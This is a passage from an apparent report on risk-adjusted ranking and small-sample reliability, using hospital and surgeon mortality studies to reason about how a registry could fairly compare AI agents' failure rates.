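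Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, tested whether case-mix adjustment could itself create bias. Adjustment assumes that each recorded risk factor carries the same risk at every hospital. Relying on this assumption when it is false can make an adjusted comparison less accurate than an unadjusted one. This error is called the "constant risk fallacy", a concept they trace to earlier work by Nicholl.

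One cause is uneven recording. Mohammed and colleagues imagine two hospitals with identical patients, 7,000 at each, of whom 1,500 die. The first records every patient's other illnesses correctly and has a ratio of 100. The second misses many of them, so its patients look healthier than they are. Its expected deaths fall to 743 and its ratio rises to 202. The same could happen to Y. If Y's operator labelled 300 of its 900 high-risk tasks as low-risk, Y's expected failures would fall from 76.6 to 54.4 at the same reference rates. Its ratio would rise to 1.34, and it would rank behind X again.

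Uneven recording may have affected real comparisons too. *Public reporting of hospital outcomes based on administrative data* (Scott and Ward, 2006) includes figures from Queensland in which 11.2% of heart attack patients died at large specialist hospitals and 15.2% at small ones. Adjustment changed these rates to 8.2% and 20.5%, tripling the gap. If small hospitals recorded fewer of their patients' illnesses, some of that increase was artificial. Scott and Ward cite an Australian study in which hospital codes missed 11% of diabetes cases and every case of dementia, but nobody had formally assessed how much such errors varied between hospitals.

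The other cause is that the same label can cover different kinds of cases in different places. Some hospitals admit mildly ill patients as emergencies, so an emergency admission there is less dangerous than elsewhere. The model still assigns these patients a high risk, which raises the hospital's expected deaths and lowers its ratio. An operator who marked every refund as high-risk would lower their agent's ratio in the same way.

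Mohammed and colleagues looked for both problems in 286,282 admissions to four hospitals in the West Midlands, including Mid Staffordshire. They tested whether each risk factor's relationship with death varied between hospitals. It did not vary for sex or deprivation, and it varied very little for age. It varied for emergency admission in every year, with emergency admission raising the odds of death by 38% to 355% more than the national model allowed for. It also varied for the Charlson index in the first two years, but the differences faded as the hospitals recorded more diagnoses per patient, which suggests that uneven recording had caused them.

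High-risk tasks multiply the odds of failure by about 13.5 for X and 8.6 for Y, but this difference does not prove bias. X's operator may label only the very worst tasks as high-risk, in which case X's ratio is unfair. Or X may handle hard tasks badly, which the ratio should measure. No statistical method can separate these explanations, so someone has to find out how each operator assigns the label. Mohammed and colleagues suggest distrusting any risk factor whose recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital.

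The ratio's developers replied that the size of the bias was what mattered. Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), in *Monitoring mortality*, called the two-hospital example extreme and artificial. In a later comment on their article *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios* (2011), they wrote that the effect of coding in a given year was "more modest than critics suspect", despite occasional exceptions. For screening, they thought it did not matter whether a hospital's ratio was 118 or 122. But Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* points to a chart from the developers' own unit, on which a hospital with 2.5 diagnoses per patient would have a ratio 15 to 20 points higher than one with 5.5 to 6. That difference is enough to change a league table, even if the worst hospitals would still stand out.

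### How much a death rate can reveal

Lilford and Pronovost raised a broader objection that would apply even if the adjustment were perfect. In an American study, 0.25% of admissions ended in an avoidable death, and about 5% of admissions end in death overall, so they calculated that about one hospital death in 20 is preventable. On these figures, a hospital with twice the usual number of preventable deaths would have a ratio of 105 instead of 100. Ratios vary by about 60% across UK hospitals, so most of the variation must come from something other than preventable deaths. They therefore objected to blaming Mid Staffordshire for 400 excess deaths based on its ratio.

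Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, tested whether hospitals' mortality ratios were associated with their shares of avoidable deaths. Trained doctors reviewed the records of patients who had died at 34 English hospital trusts and judged which deaths had at least a 50% chance of being avoidable. They found no significant association. According to a summary by LSHTM, the London university where several of the researchers worked, weaknesses in both measures may partly explain this result.

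The developers' best evidence was Mid Staffordshire. In *A plea for reason*, Jarman, Aylin and Bottle (2010) argue that poor care there would probably have continued without the mortality alerts. The regulator relied on hospitals' assessments of their own compliance, and when it checked hospitals it considered at risk, two-thirds of those assessments were wrong. Lilford and Pronovost had suggested that inspectors might find equally bad care at other hospitals if they looked as hard. Jarman and colleagues answered that inspections sometimes find no problems. Both sides had interests to declare. Dr Foster Intelligence funded the Imperial unit, and the West Midlands health authority had commissioned the study by Mohammed and colleagues.

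One successful alert is good evidence that a high ratio can lead inspectors to bad care, but it isn't enough to estimate how many alerts are false or how many bad hospitals have ordinary ratios. Inspectors could estimate both by also visiting a random sample of hospitals with no alerts. An agent registry could run the same check with less effort by reading a sample of logs from agents with ordinary ratios.

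The objection about preventable deaths is weaker for agents if a failure means a broken rule, because an agent usually has some control over whether it breaks a rule. The objection is stronger if a failure means a complaint or a lost customer, which can have many causes besides the agent.

### When the recording of risk changes

Publishing adjusted results gives hospitals a reason to record more risk factors for their patients. Mid Staffordshire appeared in the top ten of Dr Foster's league table in November 2009, while its chief executive admitted that much still needed fixing. The hospital's mortality ratio for broken hips was 19.87, which would mean these patients died less than a fifth as often as expected. The hospital attributed the figure to "substantially improved coding procedures". Basildon and Thurrock, the trust with the worst ratio in that year's guide, responded by recruiting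 more coders.

The code for palliative care has an especially large effect, because the model assumes that these patients came to hospital to die. According to Straight Statistics, English hospitals used it for fewer than 400 deaths a month in 2004 and for 1,800 a month by 2009. Some hospitals applied it to more than half of their deaths in 2008–09, when the average was 7.8%. Such frequent use was not necessarily dishonest, since some areas have few other places for people to die. Jarman replied that palliative coding substantially changed only a few hospitals' ratios, and that analysts can detect sudden changes in coding. He recommended checking whether the actual number of deaths also falls.

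Recorded risk factors also rose in New York after the state began reporting on heart surgery in the late 1980s, as Green and Wintfeld described in 1995. Normand and Shahian cite their work to explain that surgeons have an incentive to record more emergencies or more patients in shock, because this raises their expected deaths and so lowers the ratio. They also describe how surgeons can exploit the rules on which operations count. If a state reports only bypass operations done on their own, a surgeon who expects a bad result can add a trivial second procedure, such as closing a small hole in the heart, and the case drops out of the published figures. Massachusetts blocked this by counting a bypass with that procedure as a bypass alone.

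Better recording does not explain every improvement. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* found that most English trusts changed some of their data after an alert about heart attacks or sepsis. These changes raised the relative risk of death by 1% to 5%, so they could not explain why it fell after the alerts. Chance may still explain some of the fall, since hospitals tend to trigger alerts during unusually bad periods.

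Errors in deciding which cases to count can distort adjusted rates more than errors in recording risk factors. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared hospitals' administrative codes with a review of patients' charts. When researchers identified sepsis patients from the charts and took only the risk factors from the codes, hospitals' adjusted death rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates based entirely on charts. The correlation fell to 0.09 when they also used the codes to decide who had sepsis. Similarly, a registry of AI agents' refund disputes would first require every operator to agree on what counts as a refund dispute.

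### What operators would need to log

An operator who wants a fair comparison has to record the risk of each task as well as its outcome.

| What to log for each interaction | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The request and the customer's account as they stood on arrival | Measures risk before the agent can affect it |
| The sum at stake, whether the action is reversible, and the agent's permissions | Gives risk factors that mean the same at every operator |
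| The rule that sent the task to this agent | Reveals whether the agent receives only easy tasks |
| Any refusal or escalation, and how the task eventually ended | Keeps hard tasks in the record |
| The version of the model, software and instructions | Separates old agents from new ones |
| Who or what checked for failures, and how | Separates safe agents from poorly monitored ones |

Adjustment works better with measured facts than with labels. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* adjusts hospital death rates with blood test results instead of diagnoses. Two identical patients may get different diagnoses at different hospitals, but their blood results should be the same, and the results are harder to manipulate. The amount of a refund has the same advantage over an operator's "high-risk" label. Where labels are unavoidable, one classifier should label every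 operator's tasks. The registry should also keep the original requests so that it can relabel old tasks when the definitions change. English hospitals changed how they coded sepsis, and *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* found that this altered the expected death rate and made it harder to compare a hospital's results over time.

Operators also need a common rule for when one interaction ends and the next begins. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* raises this problem for hospitals, where a patient who is readmitted four times counts as five admissions but at most one death. An agent that closes and reopens a session during one long dispute would lower its failure rate in the same way.

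Someone independent should check the logs. For the first Massachusetts report on heart surgery, auditors examined 500 cases, including every death. Three senior surgeons then reviewed 724 patient charts, focusing on the most influential risk factors and on operations in the unreported category. They made 835 changes, all unanimous.

Even good logs may be a poor basis for predicting risk. In the study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, predictors that used only the text of a coding task and the name of the software project ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 60% of the time. The predictor that used the designers' difficulty levels did so 83% of the time, on a different benchmark. An operator in ordinary business has the text of each request but no difficulty level assigned by a designer.

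### When to assign tasks at random

Random assignment avoids much of this difficulty. If a company assigns each dispute to X or Y by coin toss, both agents will get about the same share of abusive customers, even if nobody records who is abusive. Adjustment doesn't guarantee this balance. *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* tested four methods of case-mix adjustment on medical comparisons without random assignment, and none adequately removed the bias.

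Random assignment is the better choice when one operator can use either agent for the same work, the important risks are hard to measure, and a failure would be tolerable. The operator can randomise separately within low-risk and high-risk tasks, so that neither agent gets more of the high-risk ones by chance. It should count each task against the agent that first received it, even if that agent then escalated it. The same people should check both agents' work without knowing which agent did it.

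Randomising does not reduce the number of tasks required. If X and Y really failed in 12% and 8% of high-risk tasks, each would need to handle about 880 such tasks for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference, and X has handled 100.

Sometimes random assignment is impossible or unwise. A regulator cannot send one company's customers to another company's agent, and nobody should give an agent with 12 sessions half of the most dangerous tasks to complete its record. The result of a randomised experiment also applies only to the tasks it included. A company that randomised refund disputes would learn little about which agent is safer at changing customers' passwords.

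## Studies of hospitals and surgeons with few cases

Adjusting for case mix makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't make up for having few cases. Hospitals and surgeons have often performed a particular operation only a few times, and researchers have calculated how much we can learn from such short records. Some also checked rankings against the outcomes of each hospital's later patients.

### How many operations it takes

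Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004), in *Surgical mortality as an indicator of hospital quality*, studied seven operations for which a US government agency had recommended death rates as a measure of quality. They calculated how many cases a hospital would need for a death rate of twice the national average to show up reliably. They then used a national sample of hospital records from 2000 to estimate how many hospitals handled that many cases in three years.

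| Operation | Cases needed | Hospitals with enough cases |
|---|---|---|
| Craniotomy (opening the skull) | 64 | 33% |
| Oesophageal resection | 77 | 1% |
| Pancreatic resection | 86 | 2% |
| Children's heart surgery | 138 | 25% |
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm repair | 195 | 8% |
| Heart bypass | 219 | 90% |
| Hip replacement | 2,668 | under 1% |

Detecting a rise in the death rate takes fewer cases when the operation is more dangerous. About 10.7% of patients died after craniotomy, compared with 0.3% after hip replacement. (For a rise from 0.3% to 0.6%, the power formula used earlier for agents gives the same 2,668 cases.) But most hospitals rarely perform the dangerous operations. Heart bypass was the only one of the seven operations that was both risky enough and common enough for death rates to be informative at most hospitals.

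Agents' work may follow the same pattern, with thousands of harmless questions for every large refund dispute. If the average agent breaks a rule in 2% of sessions, it takes about 390 sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting an agent that breaks one in 4%. Only D and E have records that long, and only E's would be long enough for a type of failure that normally occurs in 0.3% of sessions.

### Hospitals with no deaths

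A hospital with no deaths, like agent A, looks like the safest choice. In *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery*, Dimick and Welch (2008) tested whether such hospitals are in fact safer. They used Medicare data on five operations to identify hospitals with no deaths from 1997 to 1999, then compared those hospitals' death rates in 2000 with those of all other hospitals.

| Operation | No earlier deaths | Other hospitals | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
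|---|---|---|---|
| Heart bypass | 4.0% | 5.0% | 0.81 (0.61 to 1.04) |
| Colon cancer resection | 6.0% | 6.6% | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Lung cancer resection | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.96 (0.80 to 1.15) |
| Aortic aneurysm repair | 6.3% | 5.8% | 1.09 (0.92 to 1.29) |
| Pancreatic cancer resection | 11.2% | 8.7% | 1.29 (1.04 to 1.59) |

Chance could explain the difference for four of the operations, but for pancreatic cancer, the hospitals with perfect records later had significantly more deaths.

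Many of the hospitals had perfect records because they had few cases. The surgeon David Gorski, discussing the study in *Surgery* on his blog Respectful Insolence (2008), noted that these hospitals did far fewer of each operation than the others, and only a quarter as many colon cancer resections. *Ranking Hospitals on Surgical Mortality* (Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer, 2010) reports that the median hospital performing pancreatic surgery had three Medicare cases in 2003 and 2004 combined. With a death rate of 8.7%, a hospital with three patients has a 76% chance of no deaths.

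Choosing a hospital with no deaths therefore often meant choosing a small one. That puts patients at greater risk if small hospitals are worse than average, but not if they are average. The result for heart bypass is less discouraging. The estimated risk was 19% lower, although the interval includes zero difference. A perfect record is more informative when it is long, because a hospital with a 5% death rate would have only a 0.6% chance of completing 100 bypasses without a death.

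### Finding a poor surgeon

Individual surgeons have even fewer cases than hospitals. In June 2013, England's health service began publishing death rates for individual surgeons' patients. Walker, Neuburger and colleagues asked how many surgeons did enough operations for these figures to be useful. They defined a poor surgeon as one whose patients died at twice the national rate.

*Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013), a summary by their university, LSHTM, gives typical caseloads of about 100 operations a year for heart surgeons and ten for bowel cancer surgeons. The typical bowel cancer caseload would have to be ten times higher to give even a 60% chance of detecting a poor surgeon. With three years of data, about three-quarters of heart and hip fracture surgeons had enough operations, but only 17% of bowel cancer surgeons and 9% of surgeons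 who removed part of the oesophagus or stomach did. With five years of data, the last two figures rose to about a third.

These shares depend on the required chance of detection. 2 Minute Medicine's *Low statistical power leads to false reassurance when examining surgical outcomes* reports that, for a 70% chance, no more than 1% of surgeons in any of the four specialties had enough operations in one year. With five years of data, the share ranged from 17% to 79%.

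Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) did a similar analysis in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, using results that UK surgeons published for 2010 to 2014. Multiplying the average caseload by the death rate gives few deaths to count.

| Operation | Surgeons | Death rate | Average caseload | Expected deaths per surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 742 | 3.0% | 55 | 1.7 |
| Oesophagus or stomach cancer | 195 | 4.5% | 23 | 1.0 |
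| Aortic aneurysm | 417 | 2.2% | 32 | 0.7 |
| Hip replacement | 1,625 | 0.4% | 48 | 0.2 |
| Thyroid | 175 | 0.08% | 69 | 0.06 |
| Weight loss | 124 | 0.07% | 75 | 0.05 |

A colon cancer surgeon with an average caseload and three times the average death rate had an estimated chance of about 20% of falling outside the 95% limits of a funnel plot. For the three operations with the lowest death rates, the chance was below 20% even for a surgeon with five times the average rate. All but one surgeon across the six operations were rated acceptable in the official results, but those ratings are weak evidence that the surgeons' performance was acceptable.

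The 20% figure is probably too pessimistic. Harrison and colleagues set their limits with the Wilson method, which seems to flag a surgeon with 55 operations only after seven deaths when the average death rate is 3%. An average surgeon would have seven or more deaths only about 0.1% of the time, well below the intended 2.5%. The binomial formula sets the threshold at five deaths, which would catch 56% of surgeons with three times the average death rate. But it would catch only 23% of those with twice the average rate, so it would still miss most of the surgeons whom Walker and colleagues would call poor.

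A stricter limit protects good surgeons from false accusations but makes high death rates harder to detect. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons*, a 2015 review, calculated that if a regulator wants to flag only 0.1% of average surgeons by mistake, a surgeon who does 50 pancreatic operations a year must have more than five times the average death rate to be flagged.

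Harrison and colleagues recommend measuring more frequent outcomes, such as complications, and judging rare ones mainly at the hospital level. For agents, this would mean counting minor failures and combining the records of all of an operator's agents. A combined record is longer, but it can hide one bad surgeon or agent among several good ones.

### Pooling several years

The simplest way to lengthen a surgeon's record is to add earlier years. Using five years instead of one gives about five times as many operations, which cuts the standard error of the death rate by a factor of about 2.2. But the pooled death rate is an average over those five years, so it describes the surgeon's current skill only if that skill has stayed the same.

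Suppose a bowel cancer surgeon does ten operations a year, with a death rate of 3% for four years and 9% in the fifth. Over the five years, the expected number of deaths is 2.1, compared with 1.5 for a surgeon who stayed at 3%. Hardly anyone would notice the difference. Looking at the fifth year alone doesn't help much, because a surgeon with a 9% death rate has a 39% chance of no deaths in ten operations. Pooling several years also penalises surgeons who have improved, because it counts deaths from before they improved.

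Agents can change faster than surgeons, but a busy agent's recent record may be long enough to use alone. Suppose again that E's record covers 20 versions with 300 sessions each, and that the current version had 18 of the 120 failures. Its failure rate would be 6%, while the earlier versions averaged 1.8%. The pooled rate of 2.0% would hide this increase, but it would be clear from the current version's sessions, since at a 2% rate chance would almost never produce 18 failures instead of the expected 6.

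Harrison and colleagues suggest monitoring surgeons case by case, with a running chart of the difference between expected and observed deaths. This reveals changes in performance sooner, but hospitals have to review more surgeons who are doing nothing wrong.

### Fertility clinics and Dutch hospitals

Fertility clinics should be easier to rank than surgeons, because they treat more patients and the outcome is common. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, analysed a year of results from 52 UK clinics, covering 25,730 treatments. About one treatment in seven led to a live birth. The clinics' adjusted success rates ranged from 4.9% to 23.7%, and 18 clinics differed significantly from the national average.

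Even so, after simulating the ranking 10,000 times, they could place only one clinic confidently in the bottom quarter and five in the top quarter. Bourne Hall, a mid-table clinic with 1,315 treatments, had a rank interval from 15th to 36th. Southmead General was sixth from the top, but its 82 treatments were too few to show that it belonged in the top half.

Changes in rank were also hard to interpret. Sheffield's clinic dropped 22 places from one year to the next when its success rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, a change that chance could explain. Only five of the 47 clinics with results for both years changed significantly.

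Marshall and Spiegelhalter called ranks "extremely unreliable" summaries of performance. But clinics' ranks in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with their ranks in the next, so a patient who chose a highly ranked clinic would probably have done better than one who chose at random.

Broader categories are more stable than exact ranks, but many hospitals can still change category. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings Based on Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Hospital Compare Measures* (2021) compared two reporting periods and found that 70% of hospitals moved to a different tenth of the ranking and 34% to a different third. The periods overlapped, so some patients counted in both.

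In *Random variation and rankability of hospitals using outcome indicators*, van Dishoeck, Lingsma and colleagues (2011) calculated how much of the variation between 97 Dutch hospitals was not due to chance, a share they called rankability. They used seven measures that the government collected, typically covering about 200 patients per hospital. Repeat operations after bowel surgery had the highest rankability, at 71%. Heart attack deaths had 58% and heart failure readmissions 51%. Three measures were below 50%, including bile duct leaks after gallbladder removal, for which 29 hospitals reported no cases and the estimated real variation was zero. They concluded that none of the seven measures was suitable for ranking hospitals.

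Rankability was low for a different reason on each measure. New pressure sores were too rare to give precise rates. The share of patients who had a pressure sore at a given time could be measured more precisely, but it differed little between hospitals. More data on that measure might mainly confirm that the choice of hospital hardly matters.

Rankability counts any real difference between hospitals' figures, including differences in patients and record-keeping, so even the 71% for bowel surgery does not reflect quality of care alone. The data did not include why patients needed surgery, and repeat operations may be more common when the surgery is for an injury than when it is for cancer.

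### Which methods predicted later deaths

Rank intervals and rankability show how uncertain a ranking is, but they don't show which ranking method works best. To find out, Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer ranked US hospitals by Medicare patients' deaths in 2003–04, with and without shrinkage, and then looked at deaths in the same hospitals in 2005–06.

For pancreatic resection, the best-ranked fifth of hospitals in the ranking without shrinkage had a death rate of 7.6% in the later period, compared with 2.7% for the best-ranked fifth in the ranking with shrinkage. Of the 428 hospitals in the best group without shrinkage, 403 had recorded no deaths, and shrinkage moved all but 16 of those to the middle of the ranking.

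The odds ratios below compare the later risk of death in the worst-ranked fifth with that in the best-ranked fifth. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two groups had the same later risk.

| Operation | Average cases per hospital | Without shrinkage | With shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart bypass | 267 | 1.83 | 1.87 |
| Aortic aneurysm repair | 33 | 1.27 | 1.58 |
| Pancreatic resection | 6 | 1.42 | 4.08 |

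Shrinkage helped most where records were shortest. For heart bypass, it improved predictions only at the hospitals with the fewest cases.

It was no better at finding bad hospitals. For pancreatic resection, only 6 of the 208 hospitals in the worst fifth moved towards the middle. Shrinkage pulls an estimate towards the average but never past it, so a small hospital with one or two deaths still looks worse than average. Agent B likewise stayed last after shrinkage.

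Shrinkage may have worked partly by favouring busy hospitals, since a hospital needs many cases to earn an estimate far below the average. Dimick, Staiger and colleagues (2009), in *Composite Measures For Predicting Surgical Mortality In The Hospital*, used volume directly, by shrinking each hospital's death rate towards the rate expected for its volume. For example, a hospital with 8 deaths in 80 aneurysm repairs has an observed rate of 10%, but its volume predicts 4.0%. Its own record gets a weight of 0.15, so the estimate is

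0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 4.0% = 4.9%

They used 2003–04 data to rank hospitals by volume alone, by death rate alone and by this composite measure. For each ranking, they then compared deaths in 2005–06 between the worst-ranked quarter of hospitals and the best-ranked quarter.

| Operation | Odds ratio, volume | Odds ratio, death rate | Odds ratio, composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart bypass | 1.15 | 1.71 | 1.72 |
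| Aortic valve replacement | 1.48 | 1.73 | 1.97 |
| Coronary angioplasty and similar procedures | 1.49 | 1.84 | 1.95 |
| Aortic aneurysm repair | 1.48 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| Pancreatic cancer resection | 3.93 | 1.36 | 4.23 |
| Oesophageal cancer resection | 2.89 | 0.90 | 2.71 |

Volume was a good guide for the two rare cancer operations but a poor one for heart bypass, and the reverse was true of death rates. The composite measure was the best guide for five of the six operations and a close second for the other. Its lead over the better single measure was often small, though. For pancreatic surgery, a patient would have done almost as well by choosing a high-volume hospital.

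The raw ranking for pancreatic surgery did not identify the safest hospitals. In the later period, 7.1% of patients died at the quarter of hospitals that had ranked best on death rate, compared with 2.2% at the second-best quarter. A hospital with few patients can easily have no deaths and rank above a hospital with enough patients to have a low death rate that is not zero. Likewise, an agent with two failures in 150 sessions may be a better choice than one with none in 12.

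For aortic valve replacement, Staiger and colleagues (2009) added more kinds of evidence, including complication rates and deaths after other operations. Their measure explained 78% of the variation in hospitals' death rates, compared with 45% for the simpler composite, although the figures come from different years. An agent's minor failures and its results on other tasks could supply similar information.

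### Testing a ranking of agents on later failures

Prediction is "arguably the most important criterion" for published measures, according to Dimick, Staiger and colleagues, because patients want to know how a hospital will perform now or in the future. The same is true of a company choosing an agent. Any method of ranking agents should therefore have to predict later failures, and a registry could test this with its own records:

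1. Choose a past date and rank the agents using only sessions before it.
2. Divide the ranked agents into groups, and predict how many failures each group will have in its later sessions.
3. Compare the predictions with the failures that actually occurred.
4. Repeat the test with rival methods, including raw failure rates and length of record alone.

A complicated method is not worth using if it predicts no better than length of record. The registry should also look at the safest and least safe groups separately, because shrinkage improved only the selection of good hospitals.

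This test doesn't require a long record for any single agent, because the registry compares group totals, as in the earlier check on agents with short records.

The later sessions must include every agent in the original ranking. If operators withdraw agents that fail and the registry tracks only the agents that remain, a bad ranking can look accurate.

A ranking can also predict well without measuring safety. An agent with easy customers this year will probably have easy customers next year, so its failure rate will stay low even if it is no safer than the others. The hospital studies could not fully rule this out. Adjusting the earlier death rates for patients' recorded risks did not improve the composite measure's predictions, either because patients were similar across hospitals or because Medicare's data missed the differences. A registry could test this better by having some operators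 assign later tasks to agents at random.

The hospital rankings were still useful for predicting deaths up to two years later. An agent's ranking may become outdated much sooner if its developer replaces the model. The registry should therefore check its predictions separately for agents that changed during the test and agents that did not. If the ranking predicts failures only for unchanged agents, an agent's ranking should expire when the agent is updated.

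## What publishing hospital and surgeon results did

Publishing a ranking of surgeons can change the death rates it reports, because patients may then choose different surgeons, and surgeons may change how they work or which patients they accept. Researchers have tried to measure these effects since New York State began reporting on heart bypass surgery around 1990.

### New York's heart bypass reports

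New York's health department began collecting detailed data on bypass patients in 1989. According to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, the department gave its first results to the *New York Times* in 1990 with the hospitals identified by number, and named the hospitals the next day.

The department did not want to name surgeons. Most surgeons did too few operations a year to have a stable death rate, and the department feared that people would misread the figures, according to *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics* (Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono, 1996). The newspaper *Newsday* sued under the state's freedom of information law, won, and published the surgeons' results in December 1991. The department's advisory committee of doctors then urged hospitals to submit data that did not identify surgeons. Under a compromise in 1992, the department pooled three years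 of data and named only surgeons with at least 200 operations at one hospital. That minimum is close to the 219 bypasses needed to detect a doubled death rate reliably.

Death rates after bypass surgery in New York fell quickly. Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, studied all 57,187 patients who had only a bypass between 1989 and 1992. The share who died in hospital fell from 3.52% to 2.78%, and the risk-adjusted rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45%. Hannan and colleagues credited the state's programme with a significant part of the improvement.

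The risk-adjusted rate fell by 41%, but the unadjusted rate fell by only 21%. They differ because hospitals recorded their patients as sicker each year, and some of that increase may have come from changes in how they recorded illness.

Death rates were also falling elsewhere. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) found that the risk-adjusted death rate in Massachusetts, which published no such results at the time, fell by 35% between 1990 and 1992 and was down 42% by 1994. But *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) found that deaths among New York's Medicare patients fell by 33% between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide. If New York would otherwise have followed the national trend, the reports and anything else particular to the state account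 for about 14 percentage points of its decline.

Hannan's *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* compared risk-adjusted death rates across regions between 1994 and 1999. Rates fell significantly in New Jersey, the only region to begin its programme in those years, and stayed about the same everywhere else. This makes a national trend a less likely explanation, although New Jersey is a single case.

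### Who responded to the reports

Jha and Epstein (2006), in *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery*, found that patients who picked a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. Yet results did not affect a hospital's or surgeon's later share of patients. Chassin and colleagues had also found little change in where patients went. Hospitals with significantly high death rates treated 8.7% of bypass patients in 1989 and 9.5% in 1993.

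Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, found that a hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, or 10% of the average hospital's volume, in the year after New York first flagged it for high mortality. Almost all of these were lower-risk patients, who may have had more time to look for another hospital. Hospitals that the state flagged for low mortality did not gain a significant number of patients.

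The flagged hospitals also improved. Their risk-adjusted death rate, which had averaged 3.82%, fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first year after the flag. Some of this drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Cutler and colleagues compared each hospital with its own earlier results, which could include the bad period that led to the flag.

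More than 20% of bypass surgeons ranked in the bottom quarter of a report left the field within two years, compared with 5% of those in the top quarter, according to California Healthline's *Report Cards Might Improve Health Care Quality*. These departures could lower a state's death rate even if none of the remaining surgeons improved.

### Sicker patients in New York and Pennsylvania

The most serious criticism of the reports is that they led surgeons to avoid sick patients. If surgeons turn away the patients most likely to die, the death rate after surgery falls even though nobody receives better care. Researchers cannot detect this by studying only people who had the operation, because that excludes the patients who were turned away.

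In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) therefore looked at everyone who might have needed the operation, using Medicare records of 1.77 million elderly heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, and patients usually stay at the hospital where they arrive, so surgeons have little influence over who enters this group. Of the 1994 patients, 16% had a bypass within a year. The study also covered about 968,000 elderly bypass patients, with or without a heart attack.

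Pennsylvania began publishing hospitals' and surgeons' results in November 1992. Dranove and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in places without a policy from the change in places with it. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with all other states, and separately with nearby Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. They used patients' hospital spending in the year before treatment as a measure of how ill they were.

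| Change in earlier spending, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |

The average illness of heart attack patients changed by about the same amount everywhere, but that of bypass patients fell in the two states with reports. After allowing for other differences, Dranove and colleagues estimated that the reports lowered the average illness of bypass patients by 4% to 5% by this measure.

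The reports raised a heart attack patient's chance of a bypass by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 13.1%, and healthier patients accounted for the whole increase. Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital during the previous year, were about as likely to have a bypass as before. But their chance of an angioplasty, a less invasive way of opening blocked arteries, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points. Both groups waited longer for treatment.

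Hospital spending in the year after a heart attack rose by about 4%. Readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.2 percentage points among healthier patients but rose by about 2.1 points among sicker patients, whose repeat heart attacks also rose by about 0.4 points. Deaths among sicker patients rose by 0.8 points if the reports are assumed to have taken effect in New York in 1993, when surgeons' results were also available, but the increase was not statistically significant if they are assumed to have taken effect in 1991. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

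They also applied the same method to bypass patients alone, the group earlier studies had looked at, and found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. So the reports could appear to save lives among people who had surgery while the wider group of heart patients did worse.

The evidence that surgeons operated on healthier patients is stronger than the evidence that this caused the harm. Angioplasties among sicker patients fell by fewer than two per 100 patients, which is too small a drop to explain 2.1 extra heart failure readmissions per 100. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and other changes in care, which their data did not cover, also contributed. When they used the nearby states as the comparison, the harm to sicker patients remained significant but the rise in spending did not. Only two states had these reports, so any other change in their heart care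 during those years could have affected the result.

The reports also had a benefit. Teaching hospitals in the two states began to treat sicker heart attack patients, which suggests that patients who needed the most skilled care were more likely to get it. Dranove and colleagues thought reports might work better if they covered everyone with an illness rather than only those who had an operation, because then a hospital could not improve its figures by declining to operate.

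### Evidence that surgeons did not avoid risk

Peterson and colleagues found no loss of access in New York. The share of elderly residents who went to another state for a bypass fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass. But Dranove and colleagues also found more bypasses overall, so the rise does not show that sicker patients kept their access. Cutler and colleagues provide better evidence because they looked at high-risk patients separately and found no drop in their numbers at flagged hospitals. They did not test whether surgeons across the state had become more cautious.

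Surgeons reported avoiding risk. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier bypass patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that asked New York surgeons about two operations with the same risk. Two-thirds said they would be less willing to do a bypass, which counted in the published figures, than to repair a torn aorta, which did not.

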